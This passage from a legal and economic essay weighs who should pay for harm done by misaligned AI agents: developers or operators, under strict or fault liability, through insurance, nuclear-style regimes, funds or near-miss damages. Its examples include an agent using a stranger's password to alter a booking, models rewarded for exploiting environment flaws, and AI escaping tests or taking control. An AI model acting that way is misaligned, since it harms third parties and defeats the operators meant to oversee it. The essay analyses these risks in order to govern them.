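This works only if the wholesaler can tell which agents have the fix. Shavell's 1980 article describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. They choose the cheapest restaurant, so a clean one can't recover what it spends on hygiene. Businesses comparing agents are in much the same position. Independent tests and published incident records would help, although a developer might train its agent to do well on the tests without making it safer.

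The wholesaler must also expect to pay for most of the harm. If it pays for only 40% of the losses, the fix is worth €0.60 to it, and no price will satisfy both sides.

The developer could address the lack of information by promising in the contract to reimburse the wholesaler for any damages it owes despite proper oversight. This promise would cost the developer €0.50 per task with the fix and €2 without it, so a developer that offers it at a low price has probably made the fix. The promise must depend on proper oversight, because a wholesaler that could pass on all its losses would have no reason to spend €4 on preventing them.

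Few small customers could negotiate such a promise. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) explains that bargaining allocates risk well only if the parties know what affects the risk and can negotiate cheaply. Some firms in an AI supply chain know far more about the system than others, and victims like the fish importer take no part in the negotiations.

Recourse, meaning a later claim by the wholesaler against the developer, has the same two-thirds threshold as a victim's claim if it depends on a defect. In the French version of the cold-store case where the wholesaler could prove only a defect, it recovered €132,500 of the €665,000 it had paid, or about 20%. A developer that expects to reimburse 20% of each loss saves €0.30 per task by making the fix, much less than the €1 the fix costs. Recourse works better if a court can find that omitting the fix was careless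 and make the developer repay everything. The developer would then face the full €2 and spend €1 to avoid it.

### Who controls the agent's behaviour

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, makes the most forceful case for targeting the developer. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), he argues that an autonomous system determines its own level of care, and that only the manufacturer can influence it. The occupant of a self-driving car is like a passenger on a bus, and bus passengers don't pay for the driver's accidents. Because people who cannot prevent harm by taking more precautions should not be strictly liable for it, Wagner calls stricter liability for operators "simply counterproductive".

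Wagner accepts that operators can at least use a system less. But manufacturers can encourage this by charging more for heavier use, as motor insurers already do. Operators would still be liable for their own fault and under any strict liability rule that already applies to them, such as the one for vehicle keepers.

This argument fits the source of misalignment very well, but it fits the resulting harm less well. An agent's disposition to use a stranger's password comes mainly from its training, and the wholesaler has no more influence over that than a bus passenger has over the driver's character. But the operator decides which systems the agent can reach, and this largely determines how much harm a bad disposition can do. A wholesaler that connects its agent to an old shared mailbox is doing something quite similar to handing the driver other people's keys.

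Permissions also make it harder to charge by use. Suppose an average task for a dentist's calendar agent causes €0.10 of expected harm, and an average task for an IT company with access to hospital servers causes €20. If each type of customer accounts for half of all tasks, a developer that charges everyone the same must add €10.05 to the price of each task to cover the expected harm. Dentists would stop using the agent, while the IT company would pay for only about half of the expected harm from its use. The developer could instead charge by level of access, but it would need to know what access each customer had given, and customers would have a reason to understate it.

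Supporters of strict liability for operators argue that the operator decides where to use the system, benefits from it and is usually easier for victims to find. The European Parliament reasoned roughly this way in 2020, as did Bertolini in 2025. An operator that bears the whole loss has a reason to restrict permissions, avoid tasks that aren't worth the risk and look for a safer agent, without needing a court to tell it which of these is best.

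Operator liability has a weakness in its effect on developers, because an operator that can't recognise a safer agent can't press developers to build one. Zech (2021) warns in *Liability for AI* that strict liability for the firm closest to an accident may even lead more distant firms to take less care, if victims cannot trace the harm back to them. Zech would make producers of high-risk systems strictly liable first, and add only those operators whose main business is running digital systems. Li and colleagues would similarly hold developers strictly liable, but would extend this to firms that use AI systems only where the use is exceptionally dangerous.

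The IT company with access to a hospital's servers meets both tests, because it is an expert operator and its use of the agent is dangerous. The food wholesaler probably meets neither test, and the dentist certainly meets neither.

Which party should bear the cost also depends on technical facts that are hard to know in advance. The example assumed that the training fix prevents only accidents that oversight would miss. Suppose instead that it prevents three quarters of all accidents, with or without oversight. The total cost is then €3.50 per task with the fix alone, €6 with oversight alone and €5.50 with both, so it is best to retrain the agent and skip the oversight. A court that required the wholesaler to supervise the retrained agent would add €2 per task to the total cost.

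### What courts can see

Shavell points out that a fault rule improves only the kinds of care that courts can observe. Courts can't find out how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, so the standard of care can't include it. A strictly liable driver has a reason to check anyway.

Training an agent involves many decisions of this kind. A developer chooses which behaviour to reward, how hard to look for strange results, and whether to investigate them. OpenAI discovered only after the Hugging Face intrusion that it had rewarded some of its models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. An outsider would have had little chance of finding this out without the company's help, and even less of proving that a careful developer would have noticed it earlier.

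Operators' precautions are easier to see than developers'. The wholesaler's settings show which systems the agent could enter, and its logs show whether anyone responded to an alert. A court with those records can judge the wholesaler's care about as well as a haulier's or a builder's. A fault rule therefore suits operators better than developers, provided that victims can get the records or the operator has to prove its own care.

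European law makes developers liable mainly through product liability, which Zech describes as "de facto negligence liability" because proving a defect often means showing that the producer should have done better. Mayrhofer, in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, also sees limits in relying on defects and would add "truly" strict liability for particularly dangerous products. These limits affect Wagner's argument, which puts the cost on the firm that can improve the training, but through a rule that requires proof of a defect. If victims win only 40% of such cases, the developer still doesn't pay for the fix.

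Maarten Herbosch, who teaches AI and law at KU Leuven, thinks existing law can handle most harms caused by AI agents. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) treats today's agents as similar to ordinary products. The developer is usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and should normally be accountable. Users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand the risk. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate should not be able to put all the blame on its developer.

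In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls for targeted changes to tort law and rejects a new regime. The article is mainly about American law, but two of the changes would also make sense in Europe.

In medical malpractice cases, courts sometimes set damages by multiplying the harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it, and Herbosch would do the same for AI. In the invented example, the training fix would have prevented three quarters of the accidents that remain after oversight. A developer that carelessly skipped the fix would therefore owe three quarters of each loss, or an average of €1.50 per task, so it would rather spend €1 on the fix.

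Buiten and colleagues arrive at the same formula from economic theory. In their example, good care would have kept the probability of a failure at 1%, but a careless firm let it rise to 5%. If the failure causes €1 million of harm, the firm should pay €800,000, because its carelessness accounts for four fifths of the risk. In theory, this produces exactly as much care as strict liability, under which the firm would pay the full €1 million. But the court must know both probabilities, which it would not need under strict liability and which are even harder to establish than the facts of a single incident.

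The other change would treat bad training data like a manufacturing defect, for which American law makes producers liable without fault. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove that the developer trained the model carelessly. But misalignment can have causes other than bad data, and in OpenAI's case part of the problem was what the training rewarded. If courts extended the rule to bad training of any kind, developers would be strictly liable for a large share of misaligned acts. That may be a good result, but it would be more than a minor change to existing law.

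Herbosch's emphasis on informed users also works better for customers than for strangers, who never see the warnings. If a warning in the manual were enough to shift liability to the wholesaler, the developer would add one instead of making the €1 fix. The 2024 Product Liability Directive rightly prevents this.

Zech and Li and colleagues disagree about liability for dangers that nobody yet knows about. Li and colleagues would limit developers' strict liability to risks that are predictable given the state of the art, because a firm can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about, and the extra cost would mostly discourage useful work. Zech argues, in effect, that finding dangers costs money, and that the firm closest to the technology has a reason to look for them if it is liable for unforeseen harm. Zech's view seems more convincing for agents, because the developer decides how much testing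 to do and, without that liability, would gain from finding out less.

### One flaw in thousands of firms

Every copy of an agent usually has the same misaligned tendency. In the invented example, suppose 2,000 firms each use the agent for 5,000 tasks a year, and all of them pay for oversight. The remaining risk is 1 in 50,000 per task, so the agent causes about 200 accidents and €20 million of harm a year. The training fix would cost €10 million and prevent 150 accidents that would have caused €15 million of harm.

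An average customer has one accident every ten years and, with no others to compare it with, will probably regard it as bad luck. The fix is worth about €7,500 a year to each customer, so none of them could commission it alone. If customers report their accidents, the developer is the only firm that can see all 200 and fix the problem in one place. These facts count strongly in Wagner's favour.

Buiten and colleagues distinguish between independent accidents and failures that affect many people at once. Independent accidents are fairly easy to judge from the outside. If good training would have led to 50 accidents in a year and the developer's agent caused 200, a regulator or court has quite good evidence that something is wrong.

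An update that triggers the same flaw at 2,000 firms in one afternoon is much harder to judge. The court sees a single event and has no failure rate to compare it with, so it can't easily tell a careless developer from a careful but unlucky one. Buiten and colleagues consider strict liability the more practical rule for rare failures of this kind. The developer might not be able to pay the damages, but that is a separate problem.

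Widespread use can also create a legal obstacle to strict liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises American courts for generally imposing strict liability only on dangerous activities that are also uncommon. The Principles of European Tort Law contain a similar restriction. Agents are already so common that a court might refuse strict liability for that reason alone. This would make little economic sense, because an activity that causes €10 of expected harm each time does more total damage if a million firms engage in it than if ten do.

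### A rule that gives both firms a reason

Fixed shares cannot induce both firms to take precautions, but a rule can if it makes the operator liable when it was careless and the developer strictly liable for all other harm the agent causes. A wholesaler without oversight risks paying the whole expected loss of at least €8.50 per task, so it spends €4 on oversight. The developer then bears the remaining expected loss of €2, so it spends €1 on the fix and expects to pay €0.50 in damages. Each firm acts as if the whole remaining loss were its own, and the victims are still paid only once.

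If developers compete, the price of the agent rises by about €1.50 per task to cover the fix and the remaining damages. Including its €4 of oversight, the wholesaler then pays €5.50 per task, which equals the task's total cost to everyone. It will therefore also stop giving the agent tasks that are not worth their risk. Shavell (2005) describes a closely related rule, under which the injurer is strictly liable unless the victim was careless, and shows that it leads both sides to take the right amount of care.

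The reverse arrangement would make the operator strictly liable and let it recover its payments from a careless developer. In theory, this produces the same €5.50. But the court would have to recognise that the developer should have trained its agent differently, while under the first arrangement it only has to judge the wholesaler's permissions and alerts. If courts recognised a missing training fix only 40% of the time, the developer would expect to pay €0.80 for leaving it out, so it would not spend €1 on the fix. This is a good case for making developers of agents like the wholesaler's strictly liable and operators liable only for fault, with operators having to prove their care.

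An operator that gives its agent unusually dangerous permissions should probably be strictly liable too. A court can check whether the IT company restricted its agent sensibly, but it is badly placed to decide whether anyone should run such an agent on hospital servers. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay for any resulting harm. The operator would still need recourse against the developer, because otherwise better training would again depend on customers being able to recognise it.

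None of this helps if victims can't recover most of their losses, so which losses count can matter as much as which firm pays. A German rule that left out pure economic loss would make the developer pay for about 40% of the harm in accidents like the one at the cold store. The fix would then be worth €0.60 to the developer, who would not make it even under the strictest rule.

Victims sometimes need incentives too. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity. For drivers to drive less and pedestrians to walk less, both would have to bear the cost of accidents. This matters little for the injured worker or the fish importer, who could have done very little about somebody else's agent. It matters more for companies that run shared systems. The cold store, for example,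 could have kept its password out of delivery documents. Courts already reduce the damages that careless victims can recover, and doing the same here would preserve the cold store's incentive to protect its password.

### Useful agents that nobody runs

The main objection to strict liability is that it will stop firms from using agents that do more good than harm. Strict liability does stop some uses. In the first example, it raised the wholesaler's cost from €4 to €6, so the wholesaler gave up a task that earned it €5. That was the right result, because the task cost €6 in care and expected harm. Businesses also give up unprofitable tasks when wages or fuel become more expensive.

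Buiten and colleagues offer a better version of the objection, which is that a strictly liable firm pays for the harm it does to others but isn't paid for the good it does them. Herbosch calls this "benefit externalization" and connects it with early versions of a technology, whose users help to improve it for later users. Suppose the €5 task also produces €3 of useful experience for future users. It is then worth €8 and costs €6, so it should be done, but a strictly liable wholesaler won't do it.

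This is a good reason to support the technology, but not to exempt its users from damages. An exemption is worth most to the firms that cause the most harm. A firm whose agent causes €10 of expected harm per task would in effect receive a €10 subsidy, while a firm whose carefully trained agent causes €0.50 would receive €0.50. People like the injured worker would pay for this subsidy. A research grant or tax credit can reward useful experience directly, and Buiten and colleagues accept that choosing strict liability strengthens the argument for such public support.

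Strict liability is harder to defend when the alternative to an agent is a human worker. Buiten and colleagues expect AI systems generally to be safer than the alternatives, so a firm that avoids them may cause more harm. Suppose a human dispatcher causes €3 of expected harm per task and an agent causes €2. A German employer that chose and supervised the dispatcher carefully would owe nothing for the €3, but strict liability would make somebody pay the €2 and pass it on in the price of the agent. The firm might then go back to the dispatcher, even though the agent is safer.

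In France this distortion is much smaller, because employers already pay for their employees' wrongs even if the employers themselves were careful. In Germany it would be a drawback of strict liability wherever agents are safer than people. Agents may be safer at driving, but they are probably no less likely than human dispatchers to break into other companies' booking systems, since dispatchers hardly ever do this.

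Strict liability can also encourage innovation. Buiten and colleagues note that it gives firms a reason to develop safer products, and that customers adopt a product sooner if they trust it. Zech notes that a cautious regulator might ban a technology whose risks nobody understands well, while strict liability lets a firm go ahead if the firm itself believes that the benefits exceed the harm. Zech adds that the conditions and consequences of liability must be clear so that firms can calculate the cost and plan for it. A vague rule could deter careful firms while optimistic ones go ahead.

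Some proposals would protect firms from lawsuits in return for good behaviour. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) examines immunity for firms that accept measures like outside audits and transparency, alongside ordinary liability and no-fault compensation schemes, and suggests studying how to combine them. Immunity might work reasonably well for the permissions an operator gives an agent, because an auditor can check them. It is riskier for a developer's training, where much of the care that matters is invisible to outsiders. An immune developer would have good reason to meet the auditor's requirements but little reason to spend money on other precautions.

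## Losses too large for the operator to pay

The threat of damages deters a firm only if it can pay them. A wholesaler may well have €665,000 for the cold-store victims, or insurance that covers most of it. The IT-services company's agent has administrator rights on the servers of 300 clients, including a hospital, and could in a single night cause a loss many times the company's value.

### Why a small firm ignores most of a large loss

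Suppose the IT company is worth €10 million and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €1 billion loss. The expected loss is €1 million a year. But the company can't lose more than the €10 million it has, so its owners' expected cost is only €10,000 a year. They take only 1% of the expected loss into account, and the people and firms that the accident would hurt bear the other 99%.

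Better oversight that halved the risk for €100,000 a year would prevent €500,000 of expected harm but save the company only €5,000, so the company doesn't buy it. The company has even less reason to limit the size of an accident. Giving the agent a separate login for each client might reduce the worst loss from €1 billion to €100 million, but either loss would bankrupt the company, so the company gains nothing from the change.

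Changing the ground of liability hardly helps. Under a fault rule, a careful company owes nothing, but the full €10,000 it avoids is only a tenth of what the oversight costs. Strict liability might even encourage a larger firm to put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

The big model developers own far more than the IT company, but they could also cause far larger losses. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that a defendant's solvency limits its liability in practice. Trout also suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risk. However rich it is, a firm won't spend much to avoid liability for an accident it doesn't expect.

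### What the Paris Convention does

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. The Paris Convention of 1960 is still the most developed civil-liability regime for rare disasters, and its sixteen parties include France, Germany and Italy. A stricter version took effect on 1 January 2022 (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*, 2021).

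The operator of a nuclear installation is liable without fault. Explanatory notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) justify this by the special dangers of the activity and the difficulty of proving negligence in such complex technology. Negligence is similarly hard to prove when an AI agent causes harm, because that technology is also complex.

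Lawyers say that the convention "channels" liability to the operator, because victims can normally sue only the operator and not the firm that built the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The operator can recover what it pays from such a firm only if a contract expressly allows it. It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. A public authority designates the operator, usually the licence holder, so nobody has to argue about who controlled the reactor. Trout adds that exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more cover to the industry, since they don't have to insure every supplier against the same accident.

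The amended Paris Convention requires each country to make a nuclear operator liable for at least €700 million per accident (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended*, 2005). The old minimum was about €6 million. Countries may set lower amounts for low-risk installations. Germany sets no upper limit. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and an insurer that wants to cancel must give the authorities two months' notice. If the security falls short, the state pays the difference up to €700 million.

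Thirteen of the countries have also joined the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Where a country sets the operator's liability at the minimum, the layers are as follows.

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to €700 million | The operator's insurer, with the state behind it |
| €700 million to €1.2 billion | The state where the installation is |
| €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All the member states together |

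This amount is still small compared with the damage a severe accident can cause. Compensation after the Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, or tens of billions of euros. The treaty allows states to ration the funds if the damage exceeds €1.5 billion, so victims of the worst accidents might recover only a small part of their losses.

### Which parts would work for agents

Nuclear installations are few and stay in one place. Under the Brussels Convention, each state must send the Belgian government full particulars of its installations and give three months' notice before adding one to the list. A wholesaler, by contrast, can start using an AI agent in an afternoon, and a thousand copies may run on servers in another country. It would be unreasonable to license everyone who uses an agent, especially someone like a dentist who uses one to manage a calendar.

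Developers of the most capable models more closely resemble nuclear operators. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers. A regulator could plausibly license and inspect three firms, or even thirty. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for what it calls "Critical AI Occurrences", and would require them to insure that liability. Ordinary law would continue to govern smaller accidents.

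Strict liability, a fixed minimum of cover and public money behind it could easily carry over to these developers. Channelling all liability to one party is harder to copy. The operator of a reactor runs it every day, while a model developer has no say in which hospital servers a customer opens to an agent. If victims could sue only the developer, the IT company could grant reckless permissions at little cost to itself. The developer could require reimbursement in its contracts, but a firm worth €10 million could repay at most that amount. It would be better to let victims also sue the agent's operator if it was careless, though this would lose some of the simplicity that makes the nuclear regime attractive.

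A nuclear incident is also much easier to recognise than an AI incident, because the damage has to come from ionising radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a hospital's records disappear, the cause might be a misaligned agent, a human intruder or a badly written backup script. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

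The convention normally gives jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That works for a reactor, but it's hard to say where the accident happened if an agent running on servers in California deletes records in Lyon and Turin.

The nuclear rules on financial loss would also need changing. They cover economic loss mainly for people who were injured or whose property was damaged, and for businesses that earn their income from an environment the accident damaged. A fishing company whose waters were contaminated might recover its losses, but a caterer that only lost its supplies would not.

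### What a duty to insure would change

Suppose the law caps the IT company's liability at €700 million and requires it to insure that amount, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Point of view | Expected yearly cost | Value of halving the risk | Value of limiting the loss to €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €900,000 |
| The company without insurance | €10,000 | €5,000 | Nothing |
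| The company with compulsory insurance | €700,000 | €350,000 | €600,000 |

The company now has a good reason to spend €100,000 on oversight, because doing so cuts its premium by €350,000. It may also be unable to afford to run the agent. If its clients won't pay enough to cover the premium, the agent is probably not worth its risk. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted in 2019 that lawyers usually explain compulsory insurance as protection for victims, while economists stress that it makes firms bear the cost of what they do.

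All this depends on the insurer noticing the operator's oversight of its agent. If the insurer charges every IT company the same €700,000, a company saves no money by taking the precaution, and insurance doesn't solve the problem. An insurer could check permissions and logs, and test how often an agent uses a login it shouldn't. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customers it could affect. An insurer can learn more from such tests about an operator's precautions than about a developer's training, for the same reasons that courts find training hard to judge.

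Insurers have used premiums to reward specific precautions before. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims to find safer methods, and how doctors who adopted those methods paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment presumably helped too. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in presenting insurance favourably.

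The expert group warned that a duty to insure amounts to a ban on a new technology if no insurer will cover it. Caps on liability make cover easier to find, and the Parliament's 2020 draft combined them with an insurance duty for high-risk systems. The law could also accept other security, such as a bank guarantee, although the IT company is unlikely to get one for €700 million.

### Why agents are hard to insure

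Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. It expects about 20 claims a year, costing €20 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will face more than 35 in less than one year out of 1,000, so €35 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

Now suppose all 2,000 firms use the same agent and the only danger is a bad update that makes every copy fail on the same day. The insurer's average payout is still €20 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €2 billion in the other. It has to hold or borrow far more capital for the same expected loss, and customers pay for that capital in their premiums.

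*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that dependence on a few underlying models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Misalignment is a good example of this obstacle, because copies of a model share the same tendencies.

The other obstacle is the lack of useful loss data. Motor insurers can use last year's accidents to price next year's policies because cars and drivers change slowly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a three-year claims record mostly covers products that no longer exist. They estimate that reported incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but they consider this figure too noisy to support strong conclusions. They also see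 the worst individual losses growing. Even a clear fall in small incidents would reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance coverage for agents is still unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. The wholesaler's general liability policy, for example, might pay for the worker's injury because the insurer didn't think to exclude it.

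Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026, optional standard clauses in the United States have let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The clauses define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, which is broad enough to include agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. By Trout and colleagues' count, regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. These American clauses don't change a European wholesaler's policy, but they show how insurers react to a risk they can't price.

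Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Armilla, a specialist backed by the Lloyd's market in London, launched a liability product in April 2025, and Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018. The highest limits are around $50 million, roughly a twentieth of the IT company's possible loss. Leung and colleagues caution that their comparison uses insurers' public descriptions of their cover, and the contracts may cover less.

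Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model from the policies of firms further down the chain, because such losses could hit thousands of customers at once. This may be the most important exclusion for misalignment. It is sensible for an insurer that wants to survive, but if the cold-store accident came from a tendency the model picked up in training, the wholesaler's insurer could refuse to pay. To decide whether the exclusion applied, its investigators might have to rerun the instructions on the model without the agent builder's software. A legislator that makes insurance compulsory would have to forbid insurers from using this exclusion, at least against victims, or require the model developer to insure the excluded losses.

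Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For larger losses, they would rely on governments, as the nuclear treaties do.

### Compensation funds and industry pools

A fund can pay victims when no solvent defendant or insurer is available. The expert group saw no need for a general AI fund as long as liability worked properly, but recommended one for damage by unidentified or uninsured systems wherever insurance is compulsory. In the EU, motor insurance guarantee bodies already compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Such a fund would help the cold-store worker if nobody could find out whose agent had changed the booking.

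Beckers and Teubner give funds a larger role. The fund they propose for networks of interacting algorithms would replace individual liability where nobody can isolate one decision. The law would define a pool of participants, who would finance the fund partly in advance and partly after the damage occurs. Their leading example is a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

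Deciding who belongs in the pool is difficult when the systems are in several countries. A fund also weakens each firm's incentive to reduce harm if everyone contributes equally. If 2,000 firms share the cost equally and one of them reduces its own expected harm by €15,000, its contribution falls by only €7.50. Contributions that vary with risk would help, but whoever runs the fund would need the same information about each firm that insurers struggle to get.

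An industry pool has a better chance of influencing its members. Under the American nuclear system, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry jointly pays the next $13 billion or so. Every plant owner therefore has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored warnings from the industry's own safety institute. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and to the regulator, and the company's two most senior managers lost their jobs.

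Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual insurer for frontier developers. It might well improve safety, because developers can judge one another's training better than an outsider can. It would be less good at spreading losses, because the pool would contain only three or four firms with similar models and weaknesses, and an accident that frightened investors could damage all of them just when they had to pay.

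### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, suggests that if a firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe after it happened, courts could charge the firm for the risk when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, summarise the idea as expanding punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, to reflect the loss that a near miss could have caused.

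Suppose a flaw in a model causes 200 accidents costing €1 million each for every catastrophe costing €100 billion. The developer could never pay for the catastrophe. But if a court added €500 million to the damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay the full €100 billion over the 200 accidents, and would probably fix the flaw after the first.

The calculation depends on the number of warning accidents per catastrophe, which nobody knows. An expert who estimates 20 would set the extra damages at €5 billion, and one who estimates 2,000 would set them at €50 million. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a warning accident, or if the defendant is a company worth €10 million, which couldn't pay even the lower amount. And it would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the method would have to include a duty to report them.

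Punitive damages face a more basic objection in civil-law systems. Damages there are meant to restore what the victim lost, and only the state may punish, subject to the safeguards of a criminal process. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but refused to enforce $400,000 of punitive damages. Italy's Court of Cassation softened its position in 2017, accepting that Italian courts may enforce foreign punitive awards if the foreign law provides a clear basis for them and the amount is foreseeable and proportionate. But an Italian judge still can't add a penalty to an ordinary claim unless a statute allows it.

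The objection is partly that the worker at the loading bay would receive €500 million for a disaster that never happened, on top of €60,000 for the injury. A legislator could avoid this by sending the extra sum to the state or to a compensation fund. France introduced a civil fine of this type in 2025, in article 1254 of its Civil Code. It applies to businesses that deliberately break their duties for gain and harm several people, so it would not cover a developer that had merely been careless or unlucky.

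Charging a careful developer €500 million would be hard to defend as a punishment, but easier to defend as a levy on dangerous models, with a rate that rises after serious incidents. A levy needs no lawsuit and can apply before anyone gets hurt, but the authority that sets it would be as uncertain about the ratio as the court.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. Compensation would then be impossible because there would be no claimants or courts. A firm that considers only what it might have to pay therefore counts this loss as zero, even if the law raises damages or makes a different party liable.

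Insurance can't make up the shortfall either. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think that insuring related, smaller risks may help control the risk of extinction. Liability for break-ins and escapes from tests could make developers more careful and so also reduce that risk. How much it would help depends on whether the same precautions prevent both, which nobody can measure yet.

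States that want to prevent this kind of harm have to inspect, limit or forbid the activity beforehand. They already do this with nuclear power, where an operator with €700 million of insurance still needs the state's permission to start a reactor.
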